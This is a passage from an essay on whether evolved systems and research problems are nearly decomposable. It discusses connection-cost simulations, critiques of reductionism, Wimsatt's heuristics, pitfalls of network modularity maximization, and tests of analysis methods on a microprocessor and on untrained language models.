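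They measured modularity with a standard score, Q, which is the share of a network's connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected in a random network with the same number of connections. The comparison between treatments matters more than the score itself, because even random networks have some modularity on such measures (Guimera, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004).

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
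|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a separate correct answer for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |

The networks in the second treatment were more modular, performed better at the task, and adapted faster when the question changed. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed at every level of modularity, which explains why selection for performance alone did not favor modules. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so selection for low cost pushed the population toward them. The result held when the cost was the number of connections instead of their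 length.

But in 44% of the trials with a connection cost, the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules, even though the task was designed to divide that way. The strongest evidence for connection costs in nature comes from nervous systems and blood vessels, where longer connections clearly use more resources. For gene networks, Clune and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect a cost, such as limited space for proteins to bind near a gene, and call for more work to test them.

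*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from modules to hierarchies. Networks with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical, and they adapted faster than networks without one. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was, which bears on Simon's third step.

More recent work suggests that limiting connection cost may not be enough to produce modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) notes that networks in two studies did develop modules when they learned while keeping connections short, but that both studies needed an additional regularization or optimization technique. It describes whether natural pressures alone can produce modules as an open question. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture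 for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved reservoir networks, whose internal connections stay fixed while only the output is trained. Connection cost fell steadily over the generations, but average modularity hardly changed. Networks with high connection costs had a wide range of modularity scores, while those with low costs clustered around 0.44, an intermediate value that indicates moderately distinct groups.

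Ordinarily trained neural networks are also complex working systems, and they seem to be tangled. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) split trained networks into groups and found the groups highly enmeshed. When they added a penalty for connections between groups, the groups became more separate and the networks used smaller circuits, but the groups did not become more specialized by task. If complex systems tended to become modular just by getting good at something, we would expect these networks to be modular without the penalty.

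### Modules as a side effect, and how much they help

Modules could also arise without giving any advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) divides the explanations into those in which modularity gives a direct selective advantage and those in which it is a side effect of how evolution proceeds. Gene duplication is a leading example of the second kind. When a cell copies a gene, the copy starts with the same interaction partners as the original. Repeated copying, followed by the loss of some links, can build up clusters without selection for them. If this is common, modules may be widespread even where separability is of no use to the organism, but then the clusters need not correspond to separate functions.

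Whether modules make evolution faster is less clear than it once seemed. *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* (2026) suggests that dense networks may adapt faster in populations that mix their genes by recombination. When many regulators each have a small effect on a gene, selection can act on many small differences already present in the population instead of waiting for one large mutation. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026) treat the fact that each mutation affects only a few traits as a salient feature of living things. In their model, when every mutation affects both of two traits, the trait under stronger selection improves exponentially faster. When mutations affect the traits separately, both end up improving at the same rate, which changes the path of evolution but does not obviously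 speed it up.

Simon's near-decomposability concerns how parts behave, while modules in a wiring diagram show how they are connected. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* found that moderate structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity, and that separate functions may require extremely narrow bottlenecks between modules. It concluded that a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to show how the brain divides into functional parts. Most of the simulations score the wiring, so the parts may work less separately than the modules suggest. Clune and colleagues are a partial exception, since they also checked whether some part of the network had solved each half of the task.

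### From systems to research problems

These arguments make it likely that many evolved and physically bound systems are nearly decomposable, even if nobody has ever studied them. The case is strongest for molecules, where bonding directly explains the weak links, and reasonably good for nervous systems, where connections take material and energy. It is weaker for gene networks, where several explanations compete and modules don't appear in some simulations. We can't use any of these arguments to estimate the share of nearly decomposable systems for the odds formula.

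These are much weaker reasons to think that research problems are decomposable. Bonds, wiring costs and changing environments act on things that form or evolve, whereas a research problem depends on what someone wants to know. The safe without clicks was a decomposable system, but nobody could divide the problem of opening it. Similarly, in one control experiment, Clune and colleagues gave networks a task that does not divide. The networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Networks with a connection cost still became more modular than networks without one, though less so than on the task with two halves.

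## How scientists choose problems that yield

Scientists prefer questions they think they can answer. In *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), the ecologist Richard Levins and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that the method of taking things apart looks more powerful than it is because scientists pursue the problems it can solve and set aside the others.

Levins and Lewontin called the method Cartesian reduction, after René Descartes. Deeg, in *Is The Dialectical Biologist Dialectical?* (2023), lists four beliefs they attributed to it: every whole consists of a natural set of units, each unit is uniform inside, the units exist before the whole and have their properties independently of it, and causes are entirely separate from effects. Near-decomposability requires much less, since the rooms in Simon's building affect each other and his definition allows different divisions for different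 questions. Levins and Lewontin also thought the correct division of a whole depends on which aspect of it someone is studying, so an argument against Cartesian reduction may not count against Simon's claim.

### The argument and its examples

Their argument about problem choice has four steps:

1. Analysis into parts works well on some problems and badly on others.
2. Scientists concentrate on the problems where it works, because nobody builds a career on repeated failure.
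3. The problems that science has solved are therefore mostly ones that suit the method.
4. So the method's long record of success does not show that the whole world consists of separable parts.

Martina Valković writes in her MR Online review of the book that Levins and Lewontin granted the method's success in physics, chemistry and several areas of biology. Their examples of problems it had left unsolved were the structure and function of the central nervous system and aspects of development, the process by which an egg becomes an animal.

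They were Marxists and also held that Cartesian reduction mirrors a society that sees itself as separate individuals who meet in a market. This might explain why scientists adopted the method, but the four steps would hold even if they had adopted it by accident. Money can have the same effect as careers. Levins (2003) later contrasted the "sciences of the smallest parts" with the "sciences of dynamic wholes", and research for profit with research for humane goals. One of his examples was mosquito control. People can spray synthetic chemicals or put a tight cover on the well, and a company has more to gain from the spraying.

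Scientists haven't overlooked tuberculosis, another of Levins and Lewontin's examples, but the two thought the usual account left out some of its causes. They said that medicine treats the tubercle bacillus as the cause because doctors can attack it. They considered unregulated industrial capitalism a viable alternative explanation, but one outside medicine's business. There is a better case for calling the bacillus the cause than they allowed, since nobody gets tuberculosis without it. But most infected people never fall ill, and crowding and poor nutrition raise the risk, so the bacillus alone doesn't explain who gets sick.

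Levins and Lewontin did not count how many problems biologists had tried and abandoned, and they did not point to another method that had solved one. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff, whose 1987 review Deeg quotes, complained that none of the thirteen essays in their book reports empirical research performed dialectically. So biologists may have neglected these problems because analysis into parts is the wrong method for them, or because they are hard for every method. In the second case, their neglect is little evidence of whether they can be divided into parts.

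### Soluble problems and puzzles

The immunologist Peter Medawar described the same preference with approval. In *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), he wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. He argued that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. This is sensible advice for an individual, but if everyone follows it, important problems that nobody knows how to approach will be missing from the scientific record, just as unimportant ones will be.

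Thomas Kuhn made a similar point about whole fields in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought a paradigm, here meaning a past achievement that a field takes as its model for further work, also gives the field a criterion for choosing problems that can be assumed to have solutions. He called these problems puzzles. A mix of pieces from two jigsaw boxes may have no solution, so it is not a puzzle in his sense, however interesting. Kuhn doubted that curing cancer or designing a lasting peace were puzzles either. He thought normal science seems to progress quickly partly because its practitioners concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

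While Medawar's scientist knows which problems she has passed over, Kuhn's may not, because her field can dismiss a problem as metaphysical or as another discipline's concern before she considers it. But Kuhn also described how a puzzle that resists solution for long enough can attract more and more of the field's most eminent people.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who agrees with much of Lewontin's criticism of molecular biology, gives an example in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology* (1999) of a problem that people solved without breaking it into parts. In 1710, the physician John Arbuthnot pointed out that boys had outnumbered girls among London births in each of the previous 82 years. If each year were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in 5 × 10²⁴, and Arbuthnot credited Providence. Kitcher prefers an explanation based on the work of the statistician R. A. Fisher. If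 one sex is scarcer at maturity, parents who tend to produce it will have more grandchildren, which pushes the ratio at maturity toward one to one. More boys than girls die before maturity, so more boys must be born.

Kitcher imagines a rival who traces every pregnancy in those 82 years molecule by molecule. Even if the rival could finish, his account would be worse because it would miss the general pattern. London's births had a great many causes, but most of those causes don't affect the answer. A preference for soluble problems therefore favors decomposable systems only to the extent that dividing a system is the main way to solve problems about it. Simon's argument from memory and computation makes it likely that division is often the main way, but averages and general principles also work.

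### Evolution one gene at a time

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Levins and Lewontin's book in the London Review of Books in 1986. He enjoyed their comparison of molecular genetics to a medieval army that advances past besieged castles because it lacks the weapons to take them. The main problem left behind was development. Many biologists expected to understand it once they had sequenced enough genes. Maynard Smith agreed with Levins and Lewontin that biologists would have to study development at its own level, but he expected its laws, once understood, to be reducible to molecular biology in the same sense as the laws of heredity.

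Maynard Smith disagreed with Lewontin about evolution. Lewontin had ended *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* (1974) by saying that the fitness of a single gene taken out of its context is about as relevant to evolution as the psychology of isolated individuals is to politics. Maynard Smith called this "absurdly exaggerated". Everyone already knew, he wrote, that a gene's effect on fitness depends on the rest of the organism and on its environment. But Lewontin had also argued that genes at different places on a chromosome become linked in cooperating groups, and that evolution acts on the groups. Maynard Smith thought later observations had shown this to be rare, because genes in natural populations tend to be in linkage equilibrium.

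Two genes are in linkage equilibrium when knowing which version of one an egg or sperm carries doesn't help predict which version of the other it carries. Suppose half of all eggs and sperm carry version A of one gene, and 40% carry version B of another. At equilibrium, 20% carry both. If selection has raised this to 30%, reproduction reduces the 10-point excess by shuffling the genes. Each generation removes a fraction r of the excess, where r is the chance that shuffling separates the two genes. For genes on different chromosomes, r is one half, so the excess falls to about a third of a point after five generations. For close neighbors with an r of 1%, 3.7 points remain after 100 generations. To keep a group of cooperating genes together, selection has to rebuild the excess as fast as shuffling removes it.

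Equilibrium also makes evolution much easier to describe. Ten genes with two versions each can combine in 1,024 ways, but at equilibrium ten frequencies are enough to calculate how common each combination is. So the problem of how genes spread can be broken into parts even when the organism that carries them cannot. Maynard Smith compared this to a language that adopts one word at a time rather than a set of words and grammatical structures together. There are exceptions, such as some butterflies in which an inverted stretch of chromosome keeps the genes for a wing pattern together.

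As evidence that this approach is useful in practice, he cited the spread of insecticide resistance, which biologists can explain well as selection on single genes. One important case is enough to answer Lewontin's sweeping claim, but it is weaker evidence of how often evolution works this way. A dose that kills nearly every ordinary insect favors a rare mutation with a large effect. Roush and McKenzie argued in a 1987 review that this is why resistance in the field usually comes from single genes, while gentler selection in the laboratory often produces resistance from many genes with small effects.

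Explaining a pest's resistance also doesn't show how to control the pest. Levins and Lewontin thought that plans of this kind usually fail because of indirect effects, even when scientists have described their target correctly. An entomologist can be right about the resistance gene and still not foresee that the spray will kill the pest's predators.

Maynard Smith added that a preference for wholes can mislead people too. In 1950, when Marxist biologists tended to distrust the idea of genes that influence development without being changed by it, he ran an experiment on temperature in fruit flies, hoping to show the inheritance of acquired characters, but it didn't. He thought dialectics had led Lewontin to his hypothesis about groups of genes, which might have been correct but probably was not.

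### The castle of development

By the time Maynard Smith wrote, the effort to explain development was well under way. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus had published *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* in 1980. They gave male fruit flies a chemical that causes mutations and bred many lines of descendants, each carrying copies of a single treated chromosome. In each line, they looked for embryos that had inherited two copies and died. A fly larva's skin has bands of tiny teeth that mark its segments, so they could see under a microscope which part of the pattern had gone wrong.

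Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus found 15 genes in which mutations alter the pattern of segments in the fruit fly larva. Mutations in three of the genes remove several neighboring segments, mutations in six remove part of every second segment, and mutations in the other six affect part of every segment. They concluded that the embryo organizes itself on at least three scales: the whole egg, a pair of segments and the single segment. In a 2016 account of the full set of screens, they reported about 600 mutants in about 120 genes affecting the larva's skin.

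These screens removed much of the choice that worried Levins and Lewontin, because the chemical damaged genes whether or not anyone found them interesting. The screens found an average of five mutants per gene, which also allows a rough estimate of how many genes they missed. If every gene were equally easy to mutate, the chance of missing any one gene would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, which suggests that the screens missed only about one. The real number is probably higher, because some genes are harder to mutate than others.

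Development was therefore a bad example of a problem that scientists could not analyze. Other laboratories identified the DNA of most of these genes, and many turned out to have counterparts in other animals, including humans. Some of the parts are separable. The gene *even-skipped* is active in seven stripes across the embryo, and in the early 1990s researchers showed that a short stretch of DNA is enough to produce the second stripe when attached to a different gene. Theorists had hoped that one elegant mechanism would produce all seven together. The biologist Michael Akam titled a 1989 commentary on the accumulating evidence *Making stripes inelegantly*.

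The screens don't settle the matter, though, because finding a gene by breaking it doesn't explain what the gene does. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, reductionists confuse what an experimenter does to disturb a system with what makes it function normally. If an embryo without a certain gene lacks four segments, that doesn't mean the gene makes those segments. The genes that affect whole blocks of segments regulate one another, so the position of a boundary depends on several of them.

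A screen of this kind also cannot find a gene whose loss another gene compensates for, because the embryo looks normal unless both are lost. It also misses a gene if the mother has already put enough of its product into the egg, or if losing it kills the embryo before the skin forms. A search for separate parts would therefore be expected to miss genes whose functions overlap.

Kitcher gives another reason why molecular methods, though successful, may not provide the whole explanation. In James Murray's model of mammalian coats, two chemicals react and spread through the skin at different speeds, forming a pattern that depends on the surface's area. Small surfaces get stripes and larger ones get spots. An animal's tail is always smaller than its body, so a spotted animal can have a striped tail, but a striped animal cannot have a spotted one. If coats do form this way, the explanation would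 hold whatever the two chemicals were. Kitcher thinks biologists need models like this along with molecular research. The fly's stripes show why biologists should check the genes before trusting such a model.

The screens showed that analysis could make progress on development, but it may still be true that, at any given time, the record overrepresents problems that existing methods can solve. Someone could defend this claim indefinitely by removing each problem from the list of exceptions once it was solved. To test it, we would need lists of neglected problems drawn up in advance, so that later researchers could see how many had been solved and whether they had been solved by dividing them into parts.

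Of the two problems on Levins and Lewontin's list, the nervous system has been slower to yield. *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?*, a paper on reductionism in biology, describes a 1998 survey in which specialists thought they had nearly explained muscle contraction and bacteriorhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein, in chemical terms. They reported considerably less progress on hearing and memory. The survey recorded experts' views of their own fields, and both successes reduced molecular biology to chemistry rather than cells or organisms to molecules. Levins and Lewontin also listed only two problems, and chose both because they were hard, so their list can't show how often neglected problems yield.

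### Genes that few people study

The human genome has roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and researchers can count the publications on each. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how many publications each gene would have from about 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how active it is in different tissues. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was about 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding knowledge about related genes in laboratory animals improved the predictions. The same information also predicted when a gene first appeared in a publication and how much funding research on it received from the US National Institutes of Health.

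Many of the features that predict how much attention a gene gets also make experiments on it easier. An active gene, for example, leaves more material to measure. This fits Medawar's description, but all four filters affect publication counts, so we cannot tell from the counts whether scientists avoided a gene, tried it and failed, or never published what they found. Stoeger and colleagues also found that junior scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead their own laboratories. That supports Levins and Lewontin's claim about careers, although people who choose obscure genes may differ in other ways.

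In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays and reporting of results*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) examined studies that test thousands of genes or proteins at once. The sample included 450 studies that linked genetic variants to traits, 296 that looked for proteins that bind to each other, 148 that compared gene activity and 15 that disabled genes one by one. Each study produced a list of hits, from which the researchers chose genes to mention in the title or abstract. The genes they mentioned came mostly from the fifth of all genes that already had the most publications, even though many little-studied genes were among the hits.

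Most of the understudied genes that went unreported were therefore dropped after the assay had detected them. These omissions also affect which genes later researchers choose to follow up, since papers citing these studies neglected the same genes. Of 45 proposed explanations, 33 were associated with which hits authors highlighted. Papers on understudied genes received at least as many citations, so fear of being ignored was a poor reason to leave a gene out. Authors may have better reasons, such as more confidence in a result that fits what they already know. But if they favor hits that fit known pathways, their papers will tend to confirm the divisions biologists have already drawn.

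None of this measures decomposability. Suppose half of 20,000 genes act nearly independently, and scientists study 10% of each half. They would neglect 18,000 genes, but the selection ratio would be exactly 1. The ratio rises above 1 only if scientists are more likely to study the independent genes, which neither paper tested. Scientists could instead be more likely to study the less independent ones. The most studied human gene, *TP53*, codes for a protein involved in an unusually large number of the cell's processes. Studying a gene heavily doesn't guarantee accurate findings either, as the history of candidate genes for psychiatric conditions shows.

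A list of genes also already divides the genome into parts. Studying all 20,000 human genes one at a time would still leave about 200 million pairs that might interact. Costanzo and colleagues (2016) tested most pairs in yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. They built more than 23 million strains, each with mutations in two genes, and in about 900,000 of them (roughly 4%) the combined effect differed from what the separate effects predicted. They did not select pairs for being interesting, so researchers could use a survey like this to check whether the most studied genes have fewer interactions than neglected ones.

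## How methods of analysis report parts that are not there

Scientists who chose their problems without bias could still misdescribe the systems they study. If they divide a system into parts in advance, as a list of genes divides a genome, their methods may make the division look correct whether or not it is. In the odds formula, m stands for these errors.

The philosopher William Wimsatt has written about such errors since 1980. His *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006) describes 20 of them and explains why most push in the same direction. He still considers explaining systems by their parts a powerful strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) calls this strategy methodological reduction and separates it from the claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules. Most biologists accept that claim, but they can still doubt that studying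 molecules alone is the best way to understand an organism.

### How rules of thumb mislead

Wimsatt treats the usual ways of taking a system apart as heuristics, rules of thumb that cost less than an exhaustive method but don't guarantee a correct answer. Their errors aren't random. A heuristic fails in particular kinds of cases and often errs in a particular direction, so someone who understands how it works can predict when it will fail. He explains the bias in reductionist heuristics in three steps:

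1. An investigator chooses a system to study, which divides the world into that system and its environment.
2. Both are too complex to study in full, so she has to simplify.
3. She wants to explain the system by its parts, so she simplifies the environment first and most drastically.

An investigator who assumed that the system was uniform would have no parts left to study. Many investigators start by assuming that the environment is uniform, which seems harmless.

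Methods of analysis can lead people to describe a relation as a property of one thing. Wimsatt's example is fitness, which biologists often attribute to an organism or a gene, although it depends on both the organism and its environment. Suppose plants of variety A grow to 100 centimeters at 20 degrees and 80 centimeters at 30 degrees, and the heights are reversed for variety B. A botanist who keeps her greenhouse at 20 degrees will find that A is always 20 centimeters taller, and she may describe the extra height as a property of A. Keeping the temperature constant is good experimental practice, but it means she can't learn from her data that the difference depends on temperature.

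Choosing systems that behave regularly has a similar effect. Gregor Mendel based his laws of inheritance on 7 of the 22 pea traits he could have used, choosing ones constant enough to score reliably. Wimsatt thinks this probably excluded traits whose appearance depends on interactions among genes. Mendel's model ignored such interactions, so his choice made it look more plausible than a wider sample would have.

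Wimsatt calls another group of errors functional localization fallacies. One, which can also affect studies of fly embryos, is to infer a part's function from what goes wrong without it. For example, we would conclude that spark plugs suppress sputtering because a car sputters when one is missing. But the sputtering is what the rest of the engine does without the plug, and to understand the plug we need to know how the engine burns fuel.

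Investigators can also stop looking once they have found one function. Wimsatt thinks biologists were slow to notice that hemoglobin may carry nitric oxide because they already knew that it carried oxygen. Investigators may also credit one part with a job that several share, because the other parts were present in every experiment. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan warned against this in 1916, writing that calling a character the product of a gene meant only that it was the gene's most conspicuous effect.

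### How a heuristic can hide its failure

A heuristic replaces the original problem with an easier one. People are inclined to think that the answer to the easier problem also answers the original, even when it doesn't, so they may not notice that the heuristic has failed.

Wimsatt's main example is heredity. From Aristotle to the early 20th century, people who studied heredity wanted to explain both how traits pass from parents to offspring and how they develop in the body. Morgan and his students located genes on chromosomes and explained in great detail how traits are inherited, but not how a gene produces a trait. Critics kept pointing to this gap until 1922, when Hermann Muller observed that mutations with very different effects on the body are equally heritable. The causes of transmission therefore had to be separate from the causes of development, and geneticists could study one without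 the other. Evolutionary theory then left development out for decades.

Muller's argument is a good reason to think the problem really did divide, so this example is less damaging to reductionism than it might seem. Wimsatt accepts narrowing a problem as long as people acknowledge it. The error was presenting an explanation of transmission as an explanation of heredity. He also thinks that most reductionist successes achieved without looking beyond the original system depend on such narrowing, but he doesn't count them.

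Wimsatt suggests drawing the boundary of the system differently and seeing whether the results change. This can be difficult for an experimenter, who would have to measure what she had held constant. A method that runs on a computer is easier to check, because anyone can apply it to data that has no parts to find.

### Scoring the division of a network

Many claims about modules come from network analysis, which represents a system as nodes joined by links. In a network of genes, for example, a link might mean that one gene affects another. The most widespread way to find modules is to maximize Q, the score Clune and colleagues used to measure the modularity of their evolved networks. A computer tries many ways of sorting the nodes into groups and keeps the one with the highest score:

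Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

L is the number of links in the whole network. For each group, l is the number of links with both ends inside the group, and d is the number of link ends in the group. Σ means that we work out the expression in brackets for each group and add the results. l/L is the share of all links that fall inside the group. (d/2L)² is the share we would expect if we cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random. The network has 2L link ends and a fraction d/2L of them are in the group, so the chance that both ends of a link land there is approximately the square of that fraction.

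Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with six nodes and seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. If we sort the nodes into three pairs instead, with the joining link inside one of them, Q is about 0.08. Putting all the nodes in one group always gives a Q of zero. In this case, maximizing Q finds the division that most people would choose.

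But Q can also be high when a network has no natural divisions. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks*, calculated Q for a plain ring, in which each node is linked to the node on either side. A ring of 100 nodes scores highest when we cut it into ten arcs of ten nodes. Ninety of the 100 links then fall inside arcs, and Q is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. But moving every cut one place around the ring gives the same score. The method would report ten parts, even though no place on the ring is a better boundary than any other.

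### Why maximizing Q finds groups in random networks

Guimerà and colleagues also studied random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, a network has about 400 links. If the nodes are sorted into seven groups without looking at the links, each group will have about eight links inside it and Q will be close to zero. But a search for the best division typically finds seven groups with about 36 links inside each. About 63% of all links then fall inside groups, and Q is about 0.5.

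The search succeeds because there are roughly 10¹⁶⁰ ways to sort 200 nodes into seven groups of about equal size. The chance that any given division has so many links inside its groups is tiny, but with that many to try, the search will almost certainly find one that does. The random part of the formula, (d/2L)², gives the expected value for a division chosen in advance, so it does not account for the search.

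Guimerà and colleagues found that the random network has the same Q as a network built from seven modules, in which two nodes in the same module are about 20 times as likely to be linked as two in different modules. Random networks have a higher Q when their nodes have fewer links. According to the paper's approximate formula, Q for a very large random network is about 0.63 if its nodes have four links on average, and about 0.07 if they have 100. Someone who treated a high Q as proof of modules would therefore count nearly every sparse network as decomposable, and m would be close to 1.

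Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, shows the same failure in random networks of 1,000 nodes with exactly five links each. Across 5,000 such networks, random divisions scored close to zero and the best divisions much higher. In one example, the best division had 15 apparently clear groups, although he had placed the links at random. He compares this to searching a data set for patterns, reporting the strongest one, and testing it as if it were the only one considered.

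He then maximized Q on 263 real networks from many fields and on a randomized version of each, which kept each node's number of links but changed which nodes they joined. The method found similar numbers of groups in the real and randomized networks, and the numbers for each pair were strongly correlated. Some of this correlation must come from size, because larger networks give more groups in both versions. The number of groups therefore depends heavily on size and is weak evidence of whether a network has real modules. Some groups in the real networks may still be real modules, because a network with real modules can give the same number of groups as one without.

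Guimerà and colleagues recommended always comparing a network's Q with that of a random network. This is an improvement, but a significant score shows only that the network has some structure, not that the reported groups are real. *Significant community structure via statistical tests?*, another of Peixoto's posts, starts with a random network and adds enough links to connect six of its nodes to one another. Its highest Q is then significantly above that of random networks, so the test correctly rejects the idea that the whole network is random. But the division with the highest Q contains roughly the planted group and seven others that aren't real.

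### Real modules that the method misses

Maximizing Q can also miss obvious modules. A ring of 30 triangles, each joined to the next by one link, has 120 links. Q is about 0.72 if each triangle is its own group and about 0.82 if neighboring triangles are merged in threes, so maximizing Q gives ten groups instead of 30.

Merging two groups raises Q whenever more links join them than we would expect by chance. The expected number is the number of link ends in one group times the number in the other, divided by 2L. When two triangles joined by one link make up the whole network, the expected number is 7 × 7/14, or 3.5, so Q is higher if they stay separate. In the ring of 30, it is 8 × 8/240, or about 0.27, so a single link is enough to merge neighboring triangles. The triangles are almost the same in the two networks, but the method separates them in one and merges them in the other because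 of links elsewhere.

Maximizing modularity, Q, has a resolution limit. In a network with no disconnected pieces, it can't find more than √(2L) groups, where L is the number of links. Peixoto built a network with 30 groups, and the method found 18 because it merged several pairs. When he added one large group to a similar network, the method merged small groups and split the large one into several that weren't real. A biologist who used it could therefore miss small modules in one part of a network and report spurious ones in another.

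### Fitting a model instead

Peixoto's alternative is statistical inference, in which the analyst starts with a model of how the network could have formed and looks for the division that best explains its links. In the stochastic block model, every node belongs to a group, and the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. The analyst also has to account for how many divisions she could have chosen.

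A simplified version of the calculation shows why this helps. Suppose someone wants to send a list of the 400 links in the random network of Guimerà and colleagues, using as few bits as possible. If she first sends the division into seven groups, the recipient knows where the links are denser, so she can describe them in fewer bits. With 252 links inside groups and 148 between them, this saves about 380 bits. But it takes about 530 bits to specify which of the 10¹⁶⁰ possible divisions she means, so the message gets longer and she should conclude that she has no evidence of groups. If 350 of the links were inside groups, the division would save about 820 bits, and sending it would make the message shorter.

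Inference also avoids most of the resolution limit. It recovered all 30 groups in Peixoto's test and was still correct when he added the large one. In a network with a million nodes and five million links, maximizing Q can find at most about 3,200 groups, while inference can find up to tens of thousands.

Peixoto developed some of these methods, and he generated the test networks from the same kind of model that the inference then fits. Real networks did not form that way, so the tests show only that inference works when its assumptions hold. The evidence from real networks is less direct. He cites a study of 572 networks by Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, who judged methods by how well they predict links. They found that maximizing Q fits noise here too, as do other methods that have no model of how the links arose.

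Inference can also find groups that are not modules, such as a densely linked core and its sparse edge, or groups whose members link only to members of a different group. In *Statistical Inference of Assortative Community Structures* (2020), Zhang and Peixoto fitted real networks with one model that allows only groups whose members link mostly to each other, and with others that allow any pattern, then compared how well each explained the links. In many of the networks, the usual methods had exaggerated how strongly the nodes divide into modules. These examples are direct evidence that the methods can misdescribe real data, but they don't establish how often this happens.

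### A microprocessor with known parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip whose parts engineers already understand. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, connect to one another. Jonas and Kording used this work to simulate the whole chip running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

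Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by looking at what people or animals can't do after it is damaged. Jonas and Kording tested a chip's transistors in a similar way, forcing each one in turn to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
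| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 transistors that stopped only one game are not dedicated to that game, although the results could be misread as showing Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the damage has disrupted. Jonas and Kording thought the results were unlikely to generalize to other games. The 1,565 transistors in the last row may still have a function, because the test covered only the start of three games.

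This is the spark plug error again, and the investigators' categories also don't match the chip's parts. The chip has an adder and registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, but no separate parts for different games. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because it is very hard to find a behavior that uses only one of the brain's abilities.

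Several of their other tests also gave misleading results:

- For a few transistors, the rate of switching depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Neuroscientists often use this kind of relationship to infer what a neuron does, but none of the five transistors they showed had any direct role in setting brightness.
- A method for finding cell types from wiring sorted some of the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups did reflect real differences in how engineers had used the transistors, such as whether they stored information.
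- A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Jonas and Kording also measured how often transistors switched together. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation. But when they shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the shuffled data did not come close to matching how often many transistors switched at once. An investigator who measured only pairs could therefore mistake strongly coordinated parts for nearly separate ones.

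These results are weaker evidence about decomposability than they might appear, because engineers designed the processor as a system of separate parts. The methods attributed the wrong functions to those parts, but that error does not make decomposable systems look more common. Estimating m would require applying the methods to a chip with no separate parts.

Jonas and Kording also warned that what is true of a processor may not be true of a brain. Neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors, and a brain can partly compensate for damage. But a processor should be easier to understand than a brain, so they think neuroscientists have little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains.

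### Features in untrained language models

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders, one method for finding parts, on untrained neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as references to a particular city. To check, they often have a separate language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

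Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models whose internal weights were random, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The features scored about as well as those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites this work, examines more broadly whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

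A sparse autoencoder may find real features in a trained model, but a high score isn't evidence of them if an untrained model gets one too. Even a network with random weights responds similarly to similar words, so the features an autoencoder finds in it may come from patterns in the text rather than from how the network works.

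## Cases in biochemistry and genetics where the search for separate parts misled

Engineers know how the MOS 6502 divides into parts, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against the known design. Biologists have no design drawing for a cell, and they usually learn that they divided one wrongly only when a better account replaces theirs. They may have looked for separate parts in a system that has none, looked for the wrong parts, or found the right parts but missed how they depend on one another. Only the first mistake can add to m in the odds formula, because m counts systems without separable parts that the record lists as decomposable.

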